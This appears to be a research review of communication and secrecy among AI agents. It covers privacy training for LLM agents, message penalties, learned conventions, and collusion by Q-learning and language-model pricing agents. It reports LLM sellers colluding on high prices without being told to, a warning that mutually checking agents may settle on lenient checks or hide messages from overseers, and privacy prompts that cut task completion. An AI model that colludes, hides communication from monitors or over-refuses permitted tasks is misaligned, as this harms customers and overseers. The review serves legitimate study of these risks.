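| Qwen3-8B | None | 74.6 | 41.2 | 13.3 |
| | Keyword reward | 42.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 |
| | Reward based on human comments | 41.2 | 48.8 | 28.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | None | 56.1 | 53.4 | 19.1 |
| | Keyword reward | 38.3 | 61.5 | 21.9 |
| | Reward based on human comments | 28.6 | 51.2 | 32.6 |

The keyword reward cut leaks sharply, but both models omitted more of what the task needed. For Nemotron, the share of messages with neither fault rose by less than three percentage points. The reward based on human comments did better on every measure. Part of its advantage may come from the training data, since Tamber and colleagues trained the models given this reward on scenarios much like the test ones, and trained the keyword-reward models on Lan and colleagues' simpler tasks.

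Small models still do much worse than large ones. GPT-5.5, the best model that Tamber and colleagues tested, leaked in 23.3% of scenarios and had neither fault in 63.2%. A prompt that stressed privacy improved these figures to 14.5% and 70.7%. Everyday leak rates are probably lower, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which models had already leaked. Privacy prompts can also make a model too cautious. In one single-agent set-up in *PiSAs* (2026), a strong privacy prompt cut violations from 10.3% to 2.1% but also cut the share of tasks completed from 86.1% to 74.1%.

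There is not always a correct answer about what an agent should withhold. Two people judging the same message agreed about 78% of the time on whether it leaked information. Anyone designing a reward for appropriate disclosure has to decide how to settle such disagreements.

### Acting as if the secret were absent

A deeper weakness of a keyword check is that it can miss what an agent reveals by its choice of reply. In the corridor example, Alice withholds the prize's location only if she behaves the same way wherever it is. Suppose an employer's agent asks a clinic's agent whether a patient has cancer. The clinic's agent answers "no" for patients who don't and "I can't discuss that" for patients who do. The replies need not contain a restricted keyword, but the choice between them reveals the diagnosis every time.

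*It Takes Two* (2026) defines ideal disclosure in a way that would rule this out:

π(· | needed facts, restricted facts, task) = π(· | needed facts, task)

The agent should complete the task, and each response should be as likely when it has the restricted facts as when it doesn't. The study measures any difference as a KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities with and without those facts. This closely resembles the penalty that Strouse and colleagues apply to Alice, except that the comparison is with a policy that lacks the secret instead of one averaged over the possible secrets.

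Training directly on this divergence made models more discreet but also much less complete. Removing the restricted facts from the comparison copy does not show the model which of the remaining facts it should use. The study therefore trains the model to stay close to two copies of itself at once. One copy is given explanations of why the task needs certain facts, and the other is given explanations of why the model should withhold the rest. The model writes these explanations itself, using labels that mark which facts to use and which to withhold.

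On Lan and colleagues' test tasks, this method produced more fully correct messages than the keyword reward for all seven models. The largest gap was for Qwen3-4B with reasoning, whose messages were fully correct 26.0% of the time before training, 26.9% with the keyword reward and 57.3% with the two copies. But as they learned discretion, four of the seven models, including this one, became less likely to include every required fact than they had been before training.

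Small leaks also add up, as they did for Alice's steps. According to results quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when each prompt was run five times. The model leaked different facts on different runs of the same prompt, so a single clean test is weak evidence that a secret is safe. *It Takes Two* measured the same build-up in a version of Qwen3-4B. After 48 tasks, the violation rate was about 26% for the untrained model and 21% with the keyword reward, but below 5% with the two-copy method. The study checked for leaks only in final responses, not in the model's written reasoning or tool use.

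In all of these tests, the recipient only receives what the agent sends. In a negotiation, the seller may ask a series of questions to find out the buyer's top price. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that social norms about appropriate sharing do not cover such an opponent. It trains language-model agents to protect the person they represent from opponents that probe for information they can exploit.

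## What do limits and charges on messages do?

Limiting or penalising messages can keep information secret, but it can also help teammates perform better even when they have nothing to hide from one another.

One reason is bandwidth. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, start from a standard result in engineering. A noiseless channel with a bandwidth of B hertz and K distinguishable signal levels carries at most 2B log₂ K bits per second. If the agents send n messages per second, the average entropy of a message can be at most

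2B log₂ K / n

With 1,000 hertz, four levels and 100 messages per second, this is 40 bits.

Messages can also be a distraction, because the receiver has to learn which parts of them matter. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used a game in which five agents, drawn at random from a pool of 20, each pulled one of five levers. The team's score was the share of levers pulled by at least one agent, which averages 67% when agents pull at random. Larger vocabularies generally helped, but when each message was a single symbol, scores fell once the vocabulary exceeded 128 symbols.

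In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) had ten agents search a map in the strategy game StarCraft for one enemy, training them all on the group's average reward. The agents found the enemy in 18.0% of games when they sent no messages, but in only 9.2% when they all broadcast all the time. The broadcasting agents tended to gather in one place and search from there together.

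Finally, agents may have reason to stay quiet because a rival may be listening. Singh and colleagues compare this to a sports team that doesn't talk during a match to avoid giving away its strategy.

### Charging for information

Wang and colleagues' method, Informative Multi-Agent Communication (IMAC), trains each agent to maximise

J = E[Q] − β · I(X; M)

Here E[Q] is the expected future reward, M is the agent's message, and X is the information available to the agent when it composes the message, which is its own observation and whatever it has just received. This is an information regulariser like the penalty for revealing a goal, but it applies to messages instead of actions. Researchers call such a penalty an information bottleneck.

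To calculate the mutual information exactly, the training procedure would need the average distribution of messages over everything the agent might observe. That is hard to compute when messages are lists of real numbers, so IMAC replaces it with a fixed bell curve, z(m), and uses the bound

I(X; M) ≤ average of KL( π(m | x) ‖ z(m) )

Like the estimate used to train Alice to hide her goal, this bound may overstate the information but can't understate it.

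Suppose the prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, Alice tells Bob which one by sending a single number, and z has mean 0 and variance 1. If she sends 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, with random noise of variance 0.75 added, the KL term is 0.21 bits and Bob can guess correctly 72% of the time. If she sends 0.9 or −0.9 with noise of variance 0.19, the KL term is 1.20 bits and he can guess correctly 98% of the time. The second figure overstates how much she tells him about the prize's location, which can't exceed 1 bit. A higher β pushes her towards the first kind of message.

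The numbers she sends have an overall variance of 1 in both cases. This matters because bandwidth limits a message's entropy, and pure noise has plenty of entropy but carries no information. In IMAC, β controls how much information the messages carry, while the width of z controls how widely their numbers spread and therefore how much bandwidth they need.

Wang and colleagues tested IMAC on agents that had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. It learned faster than three earlier methods designed for limited bandwidth. When the researchers tightened the channel after training by shrinking the variance of the messages, IMAC agents were harmed less than agents trained with unrestricted messages. Moderate compression worked best, with performance dropping when the variance of z was above or below 1 and when β was far from an intermediate value.

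In a second task, four predators chased two faster prey. IMAC predators scored highest against four of the five kinds of prey. When the researchers cut the message variance to 1, IMAC predators outscored predators trained without a limit against prey that had also trained without one, but scored lower than them against every kind of IMAC-trained prey. These results only partly support the claim that IMAC copes better with a tight channel.

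*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) still uses the bottleneck and makes the same trade-off, but evaluates a message by how well it predicts what the receiver will observe next.

### Learning when to speak

Singh and colleagues' system, IC3Net, lets each agent decide whether to send anything at all. An agent's network keeps a list of numbers, h, that summarises what it has seen so far. At each step, a small part of the network called the gate outputs g = 1 (speak) or g = 0 (stay silent). Each agent then receives

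C · Σ gₖhₖ / (J − 1)

where the sum runs over the other agents, J is the number of agents and C is a learned matrix. Training adjusts the content of messages by passing corrections between agents, as in DIAL, and adjusts the gate with REINFORCE, using the agent's own reward.

In the main test, predators searched a small grid for a stationary prey. Each predator lost 0.05 per step until it reached the prey, and then earned a reward. In two of the three versions, that reward depended on the number of predators already there.

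| Reward per step at the prey | What the predators' gates learned |
|---|---|
| 0.05 × n (cooperative) | Almost always open |
| 0.05 (others make no difference) | Open some of the time |
| 0.05 / n (competitive) | Rarely open, and closed after reaching the prey |

The competitive result makes sense because a predator alone at the prey with ten steps left can expect to earn 0.5, but only 0.25 if its message brings a rival there at once. The prey also had a gate, and it earned 0.05 per step until a predator found it. It learned to stay silent in all three versions.

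It is less clear why a competitive predator that is still searching should ever communicate. Singh and colleagues point out that predators explore faster if they all communicate, but this benefits the group, and training rewards each gate only for its own agent's results.

The experiments also provide better evidence that gates learn to close than that closing them improves performance. With ten predators on a larger grid, IC3Net needed 52.4 steps on average, while CommNet, an earlier system in which every agent always broadcasts, needed 76.5. But CommNet also trains every agent on the group's average reward, whereas IC3Net uses individual rewards, so the two systems differ in more than their gates. In a traffic task of medium difficulty, IC3Net succeeded 89.3% of the time and CommNet 54.3%, even though the researchers had fixed all of IC3Net's gates open, so the gain must come from the individual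 rewards. For fully cooperative tasks, Singh and colleagues suggest leaving the gate open, which also speeds up training.

*When to Communicate* (2026) criticises IC3Net's gate as a black box with no explicit measure of uncertainty. It proposes deciding whether to communicate based on how far the agents' beliefs differ, measured by KL divergence.

### A price for each message

IC3Net doesn't penalise sending, so an agent has an incentive to close its gate only if speaking harms that agent. A penalty per message also discourages messages whose benefit is smaller than the penalty. CoSIR applies a small penalty of this kind, deducting 0.01 for each statement.

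Suppose the prize is on the left 70% of the time, and Bob opens the left door unless Alice sends him a symbol. The team earns 1 for finding the prize and pays 0.2 for each symbol. If Alice believes that the prize is on the right with probability q, sending the symbol changes Bob's chance of finding it from 1 − q to q. She should send it only if

q − (1 − q) > 0.2, or q > 0.6

If Alice is certain that the prize is on the right, sending the symbol gains 1 and is worth the penalty. If she has only a hint that makes the right door 55% likely, sending it gains 0.1 and she should stay silent. If she always knows the location, she speaks in 30% of episodes, and the penalty averages 0.06 per episode. With a separate symbol for each door, it would be 0.2 in every episode. The penalty therefore favours a code in which silence stands for the more common case.

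All this assumes that Bob already understands Alice. Suppose she can also stay silent in the earlier game with even doors and two symbols, so that he finds the prize with probability ½ + 2xy if she speaks and ½ if she doesn't. Once the code is perfect (x = y = ½), each message is worth 0.5, and a charge of 0.1 is small by comparison. Early in training, when x and y might both be 0.1, a message is worth only 0.02, so Alice loses 0.08 each time she speaks and training pushes her towards silence. Each message she doesn't send also gives them one less chance to improve the code. If she falls silent before a message is worth 0.1, the code never forms, because Bob has no more messages to learn from. The designer can avoid this by charging nothing until the code works and raising the charge afterwards.

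### How a price changes the code

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, studied what agents do when long messages carry no penalty. A speaker saw one of 1,000 inputs, some far more common than others, like the words of a language. It sent up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40, one of which ended the message, and a listener had to identify the input. In human languages, common words tend to be short. The agents instead used their longest messages for the most common inputs, and nearly all their messages were close to the maximum length.

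| Code | Average symbols per message |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 2.29 |
| 1,000 common English words | 3.68 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Agents, no price | 29.40 |
| Agents, price of 0.5 per symbol | 7.22 |

The preference for long messages came from the listener. Before training, speakers produced messages about as long as random typing. Speakers had no reason to keep messages short, and the long ones they eventually used were easier to tell apart because they produced more distinct internal states in untrained listeners than English words or random typing did.

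Chaabouni and colleagues then added a penalty for each symbol to the training loss. Messages became much shorter, and common inputs now had the shortest ones. In the runs they analysed, the listener identified more than 99% of the inputs with or without the penalty, so the shorter messages were as informative as the longer ones, at about 7.5 bits each. An information bottleneck might have left the 30-symbol messages unchanged, because it penalises how much a message reveals, not its length.

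Penalising length also slowed training and reduced the number of successful runs. In a version with 1,000 symbols, a penalty of 1 produced a code close to the shortest possible, but at higher penalties the researchers could not get the agents to communicate. The door example would suggest this result, since the penalty applied from the start of training.

Brevity is not the only thing a designer may want from a code. Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, trained agents to maximise

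λ_U · E[U] − λ_I · E[D] − λ_C · I(X; M)

U is the task reward (utility). D is the KL divergence between what the speaker believes about its input and what a listener could reconstruct from the message, so a low D means an informative message. I(X; M) is the message's complexity in bits, and the three λs are weights. A message can be useful without being very informative. If Bob only has to choose between a red box and a blue one, "not the blue one" is as useful as a full description of the red box, but it would help him less with a different task.

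If the task reward is left out, silence is optimal whenever λ_I is no greater than λ_C. Each bit of complexity can reduce D by at most one bit, so the gain from reducing D never exceeds the penalty for the added complexity.

In one experiment, the speaker saw a target location and the listener had to go there. The speaker always had 100 signals available, but as the charge for complexity (λ_C) rose, it used fewer of them and each covered a larger area. When there was no such charge, a higher λ_I made the agents learn faster and earn more reward. This is further evidence that agents may need help to start communicating before a designer makes them simplify their messages.

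Tucker and colleagues also had agents name colours and compared their vocabularies with those of 110 human languages. The average distance from a human language to the nearest agent vocabulary was 0.16 when the agents trained with all three terms over a range of complexity weights, and 0.42 when they trained on the task reward alone. *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, a later paper using the same method, found that more pressure to be informative helped agents with harder tasks and new inputs.

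### Do compact messages improve performance?

Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026) argue in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* that agents can communicate more efficiently and perform better at the same time. Their index divides the entropy of the agents' messages by the agents' success rate, so a lower value is better. In June 2026, they reported how adding a penalty based on this index affected five existing methods in a traffic task. The last column of the table shows the entropy, calculated by multiplying the index by the success rate.

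| Method | Success rate | Index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 0.74 → 0.90 | 7.5 → 5.5 | 5.6 → 5.0 |
| GA-Comm | 0.94 → 0.94 | 5.21 → 5.21 | 4.9 → 4.9 |
| TarMAC | 0.76 → 0.96 | 7.71 → 6.86 | 5.9 → 6.6 |
| MAGIC | 0.89 → 1.00 | 6.71 → 5.59 | 6.0 → 5.6 |
| IC3Net | 0.85 → 0.98 | 5.67 → 5.21 | 4.8 → 5.1 |

Success improved for four of the five methods. For TarMAC and IC3Net, entropy went up, and the index fell only because success rose.

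Zhang, Zhong and Yu calculate "entropy" within a single message, from how evenly the message's total size is spread over its components, so it also doesn't measure information. A message that is always (1, 1) scores 1 bit but reveals nothing, and a message with one non-zero component scores zero even if that component's value reveals exactly where the prize is. The experiment therefore shows that concentrating messages in fewer components can help training, but not that the agents shared less information.

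The penalty is meant to be weaker while success is low, so that agents learn the task before messages are penalised heavily. This would be sensible, but the formula as written keeps the penalty at about 1% of the rest of the loss, within fixed limits, whatever the success rate.

In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (September 2026), Pina, De Silva and Artaud instead train agents to send informative messages, and compress the messages separately. Their method, MARC, adds a loss that is low when messages help to predict the agents' next observations. In one task, agents had to work in pairs to catch prey, and the team was penalised if one tried alone. At the two highest penalties, agents without messages failed, and only MARC and CommNet succeeded among the four communication methods.

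Pina and colleagues then compressed each message, a list of ten numbers, with a standard signal-processing technique that discards some detail. Compressing by 40% leaves six numbers to send. Performance fell as compression increased, but the agents still learned. In one StarCraft battle, one version of MARC with compressed messages did much better than the same agents without communication. So a team can save bandwidth without penalising messages during training, but its performance drops somewhat. The prediction loss also has a weakness, because it rewards detail about the next observation whether or not the task requires it.

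### Choosing who sees whom

A designer can also leave the agents' rewards alone and decide which agents can observe which others. Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested this in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, using ten copies of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The agents played six games for 20 rounds each and could not send messages. Each link let one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs, and the researchers varied the number of links from zero to the maximum of 90.

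In the bandit game, an agent could take a safe reward of 10 or try an unknown option, which took 8 off its reward. The unknown option always gave 24, for a net reward of 16, but the agents did not know this at first. An agent that explored therefore took a risk that could benefit all the others. After each round, every agent received an anonymous summary with the best reward found so far. The links added information about which agents were choosing which options.

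Ilami and Heydari report the group's total reward, with later rounds counting slightly less, but not how often agents explored. Every choice earned either 10 or 16, so the total implies the share of choices that went to the unknown option. The total rose from 1,823 with no links to 2,031 with all of them, so this share rose from about 70% to 97%. The arrangement of the links made little difference. With 40 links, the share was between 90% and 94% across four layouts.

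This is mostly evidence that observation helps a discovery spread. There was only one unknown option, so once its value was known, "exploring" meant adopting it. With many options, observation can reduce the search for new ones. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) found that language-model agents that could watch their peers settled on the good options others were already using. With a practically unlimited number of options, all three models tested discovered fewer for themselves when they could observe others. Blocking observation in a random 15% of turns, and making agents try something new on those turns, raised the reward of the Qwen agents that could observe others, but they still did slightly worse than Qwen agents working alone.

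Letting agents observe more of each other was harmful in games where agents gained by acting against the group's interest. In Ilami and Heydari's public-goods game, each agent had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. A contributed token returned 0.5 to its owner and 5 to the group. The group's total reward fell from 9,299 with no observation links to 5,514 with all of them, which implies that contributions fell from about 66% of the tokens to 29%. The agents tended to imitate those they could see, and low contributions spread.

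The layout of the links also mattered more in such games. With 40 links, the worst layout was two tightly connected groups joined by a narrow bridge, which reduced total reward by 13% to 33% compared with the best layout. Ilami and Heydari suggest that harmful habits became entrenched within each group because little outside information reached it. They tested only one small model, with 12 runs per condition, so agents less inclined to copy one another might respond differently.

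## Can agents coordinate through channels nobody intended?

A penalty on messages limits only the information sent through messages. Suppose Alice and Bob share a reward for finding a prize, which is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The designer penalises each symbol so heavily that Alice stops sending them, so her messages carry 0 bits. But if she still steps towards the prize 90% of the time, her first step carries 0.53 bits about its location, and Bob can open the correct door 90% of the time by watching her.

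The penalty on messages may even make Alice's steps more informative. While she was sending a perfect message, a more reliable step would not have helped Bob. Without the message, each percentage point of reliability she adds to her step raises his chance of success by a percentage point. Training on the shared reward pushes her towards stepping the right way every time, and her step then carries the full bit.

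If X is the prize's location, M the message and A the action, the total information available to Bob is

I(X; M, A) = I(X; M) + I(X; A | M)

The last term is the information the action adds for someone who already has the message, and a penalty on messages does not limit it. Separate penalties on messages and actions would not be enough either. Suppose Alice picks symbol A or B by tossing a coin, then steps towards the prize after an A and away from it after a B. Neither the symbol nor the step alone reveals anything about where the prize is, but together they reveal the full bit. Trained agents may rarely find such a code, because they would have to discover both halves and how to combine them at the same time. A designer who wants a guarantee still has to measure how much Bob could learn from everything he can observe, taken together.

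### Coordinating without messages

One way agents may coordinate without messages is by signalling through ordinary actions, like the agent in Cleanup whose movements revealed where the apples were. Anyone who understands the task can interpret such actions, because the agent has its own reason to take them.

Agents that train together can also develop arbitrary conventions. For example, if a pause before Alice's first step has come to mean "left", the partner she trained with can use that signal, but a partner from another training run can't.

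Agents can also coordinate when they have no private information to exchange. Two sellers with identical costs who can see each other's prices may both learn to keep prices high. An information penalty like the one that taught Alice to hide her goal has no effect here, because neither seller has private information to reveal.

### Training agents not to rely on private codes

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates arbitrary conventions with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together, which researchers call self-play, settle on one of the nine and earn 1. With a partner from another training run, which has probably settled on a different lever, they earn about 0.11 on average. The best choice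 with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one whose reward differs from the others.

Other-play trains agents to make that choice. In each episode, the training procedure shuffles labels that make no difference to the game, separately for each agent. The agents then maximise

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the team's expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In the game with even doors, swapping the symbols A and B changes Bob's chance of success from ½ + 2xy to ½ − 2xy. The average is ½ whatever the code, so a private code earns nothing. Alice's step keeps its value, because a step towards the prize is still a step towards the prize in a mirror image of the corridor.

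The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players have to play cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5, but each sees only the other's cards. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out every card of one colour or one rank in its partner's hand. Self-play agents gave these hints private meanings. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

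Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their own partners but only 2.52 in cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs. Shuffling the colours raised the cross-play score to 15.32. An extra training task, predicting whether a card was playable, raised it to 17.65 without shuffling and 22.07 with shuffling. Avoiding colour codes barely affected scores with the agents' own partners, which stayed at about 24 throughout.

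Some private codes survived other-play training because they treated all colours alike. One agent, for example, used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Even so, twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent, compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, went further by changing how agents interpret one another's actions. When choosing an action, an agent assumes that past actions came from a fixed policy and that future actions will come from the policy it is learning. If the fixed policy is random, the agent infers nothing about what its partner saw from the partner's choice of actions. It can rely only on facts that the rules guarantee, such as that a card its partner has hinted is green is in fact green.

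In a small game that shows the effect, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to guess earns 0.5. Alice can signal with a light bulb, give up 5 to remove a barrier so Bob can see the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. Agents trained by self-play use the bulb, but when agents from different runs are paired, they score 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the bulb as random and would decline to guess, so using it would earn only 0.5. Alice therefore removes the barrier, and every pair earns 5.

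Researchers can repeat the procedure, so that a level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, and so on. The table gives average Hanabi scores. In the last column, the partner is a program that imitates human players.

| Training | Own partner | Partner from another run | Imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
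| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents scored about three points lower with their own partners because they did without conventions. By level 4 this gap had almost disappeared, because the agents were again inferring meaning from each other's choices. Agents from different runs now inferred nearly the same meanings, since each level has a unique solution in theory.

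In the corridor, a level 1 Bob ignores Alice's first step, but a level 1 Alice still walks towards the prize to save time. A level 2 Bob expects this and follows her. Off-belief learning at level 1 therefore removes positive listening to her steps, but they still carry information about where the prize is, and a rival trained differently could use it.

### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

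Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied coordination without private information. In their main experiment, two simulated sellers repeatedly choose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each is a Q-learning program, which keeps a table of estimates like the agents in Condorelli and Furlan's study. Its estimates, Q, are of long-run profit, and the situation is simply the pair of prices from the previous period. After each sale, the program updates one entry:

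Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [profit + δ · max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the situation, p is the price chosen, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the next price p′. The learning rate α sets how fast new estimates replace old ones. The discount factor δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on profit one period later. The programs choose prices at random at first and gradually stop doing so.

With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.47. At that price, neither seller can earn more in a single period by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain as

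Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so 0% means full competition and 100% means a perfect cartel. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, with 1,000 sessions each. The average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the settings they examined most closely it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other then cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their earlier level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price ended up worse off over time, typically by 3% to 4%.

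Under their demand formula, even a brief price war can make undercutting unprofitable. At the monopoly price each seller earns 0.338 per period. A seller that undercuts the other by charging about 1.66 earns 0.412, a gain of 0.074. If both then charge the competitive price for one period, each earns 0.223, which is 0.115 less than at the monopoly price. Multiplied by 0.95 because it comes a period later, that loss is 0.109, which is more than the gain.

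The threat of a price war works only on a seller that remembers past prices and puts enough weight, δ, on future profit. Even if the price war lasted forever, undercutting would be profitable for any δ below about 0.39. In the simulations, the profit gain fell to 16% at δ = 0.35, and about 12 of those 16 percentage points could come from rounding to the grid of available prices. Programs with no memory of past prices also earned little more than rounding would explain.

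### Collusion or poor learning?

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that these results give no reason for alarm. One of their objections is that the programs learn too slowly. In the middle of the range of settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is about eight years with a new price every five minutes. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, profit 100 periods away counts for less than 1% of profit today, so a seller who discounts profit at that rate has no reason to accept such long training.

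They also question whether the programs had learned to collude at all. In a version with only two prices, the programs did not systematically learn to collude, and many of the high prices did not depend on any punishment scheme. Non-collusive strategies can also produce the dip and recovery after a forced price cut. The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* in June 2026 adds that the sellers use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule tried does better. It argues that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

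Other critics found that programs could reach high prices even when they could not collude because they had no memory or put no weight on the future. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this spurious collusion and trace it to one way of exploring. If every estimate in the table starts far too high, a program tries each price until that price's estimate falls to a realistic level, and it may stop exploring before it discovers that undercutting is profitable. With random exploration, programs without memory almost always ended at the lowest price above cost. Programs with memory did the same when δ was low, but earned more than 80% of monopoly profit when δ was high enough.

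This comparison is the best evidence that some of the collusion is genuine, because taking away memory or patience should not have made such a difference if poor learning were the whole explanation. In an earlier result, both programs cut their prices further after a small forced cut before raising them again, which counts against the idea that prices were drifting back to a resting point.

The objection about speed is harder to answer. Calvano and colleagues point out that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that another researcher's faster algorithms also learned to collude. But neither point shows that a firm would choose Q-learning over a better pricing rule. The simulations show that independent learning can produce collusion, but not that it does so in ordinary markets.

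### Language models that set prices

Language models avoid the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in a similar market for 300 periods. Each model received past prices and its own sales and profit, but not the demand formula. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit. They did not mention cooperating or retaliating, or that its competitor was a computer program. Pairs of models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues have since found the same with GPT-5.2.

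Small changes in the prompt's wording affected the models' profits. One prompt repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but models given the first prompt made profits close to those of a monopoly. They also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers rewound some sessions and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices.

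*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when sellers differ. Most of the agents used the open model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers made agents "patient" or "short-sighted" by changing the time horizon in the prompt.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
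| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning program that still learns | 8% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning program that no longer learns | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences in patience, data or type of algorithm weakened coordination, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues report that collusion also persisted when firms used different pricing agents, so how agents differ seems to matter more than whether they differ.

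The two studies cannot show how common such behaviour is in real markets. Firms have begun to use these systems, and Keppo and colleagues note that Delta Airlines uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. They also cite field research that found pricing software raised margins only where every local competitor had adopted it. That fits the idea that the programs were coordinating, but researchers can rarely identify the cause of high prices from such field data.

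Sellers can coordinate on more than prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language-model firms with persistent memory divided markets between them, each specialising in different goods, without communicating directly. By contrast, the forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices. Removing the chat would have prevented the auction sellers from agreeing this way, but the sellers in the pricing experiments had no chat channel.

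### The law and the wider concern

Competition law has traditionally targeted agreements between firms, so it is hard to apply to algorithms that learn to collude on their own. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) reported no consensus on whether existing US law can address this kind of collusion.

The law has a clearer target when competitors share software or data. In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, Harrington (2024) considers when competitors that adopt the same outside algorithm have made an unlawful agreement. The US Justice Department challenged information-sharing in its case against RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software to landlords. Keppo and colleagues take their result on unequal data as experimental support for the theory behind that case.

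Den Boer and colleagues recommend that competition agencies concentrate on software that firms use to carry out a cartel or that programmers design to collude. Fish and colleagues' results make it harder to judge software by its designers' intent, because an ordinary instruction to maximise long-term profit can lead to collusion.

Hammond and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI systems may collude, in pricing and well beyond it, when people need them to compete or act independently. For example, if one agent checks another's work and both get more reward when the work passes, they may settle on lenient checks without communicating. Language models may also be able to hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text, so a harmless transcript doesn't prove that they are acting independently.

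Researchers disagree about what counts as collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, applies the term to learned prices above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues also require a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. Keppo and colleagues focus on whether prices are stable and high, since high prices harm customers whatever causes them. A definition based on prices alone is enough to measure harm, but choosing a remedy requires knowing the cause. More exploration may lower prices if the programs have not discovered a profitable price cut, but it would not remove an incentive to retaliate.

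Tests for influence between agents would show that one seller's price affects the other's next price, but this is also true of sellers that compete by matching each other's discounts. Stronger evidence of collusion comes from forcing one agent to deviate and calculating whether the response makes the deviation unprofitable. A dip and recovery in prices can mislead on its own, so the experimenter should also repeat the training with agents that lack memory or ignore future profits, and check whether either agent could earn more by changing its strategy. In about half the sessions of the 2020 pricing study, neither program could have earned more this way, and the average loss from imperfect choices was only 0.2%.

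### Changing incentives, partners and history

A designer or regulator can reduce the gain from coordinating. Short-sighted agents priced competitively in both the Q-learning and the language-model experiments, but a firm that wants long-term profit has little reason to use a short-sighted agent. An online marketplace could instead reward price cuts by showing cheaper sellers more prominently. In the calculation above, undercutting would pay despite one period of price war if it earned the seller an extra 0.035, about 8% of its profit in that period. A longer price war would require a larger reward.

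Agents can still reveal information through their actions when they gain nothing from coordinating. Even if Alice gains nothing when Bob finds the prize, she will still walk towards it to save time, so hiding its location from him requires penalising her for what her actions reveal.

Varying partners breaks up habits that depend on a particular pair. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained pricing programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The gain then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, so a single change of partner is not enough. The remedy also looks weaker for language models, which reached high prices without having trained together on the game. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this problem for two sellers that rely on the same pre-trained model.

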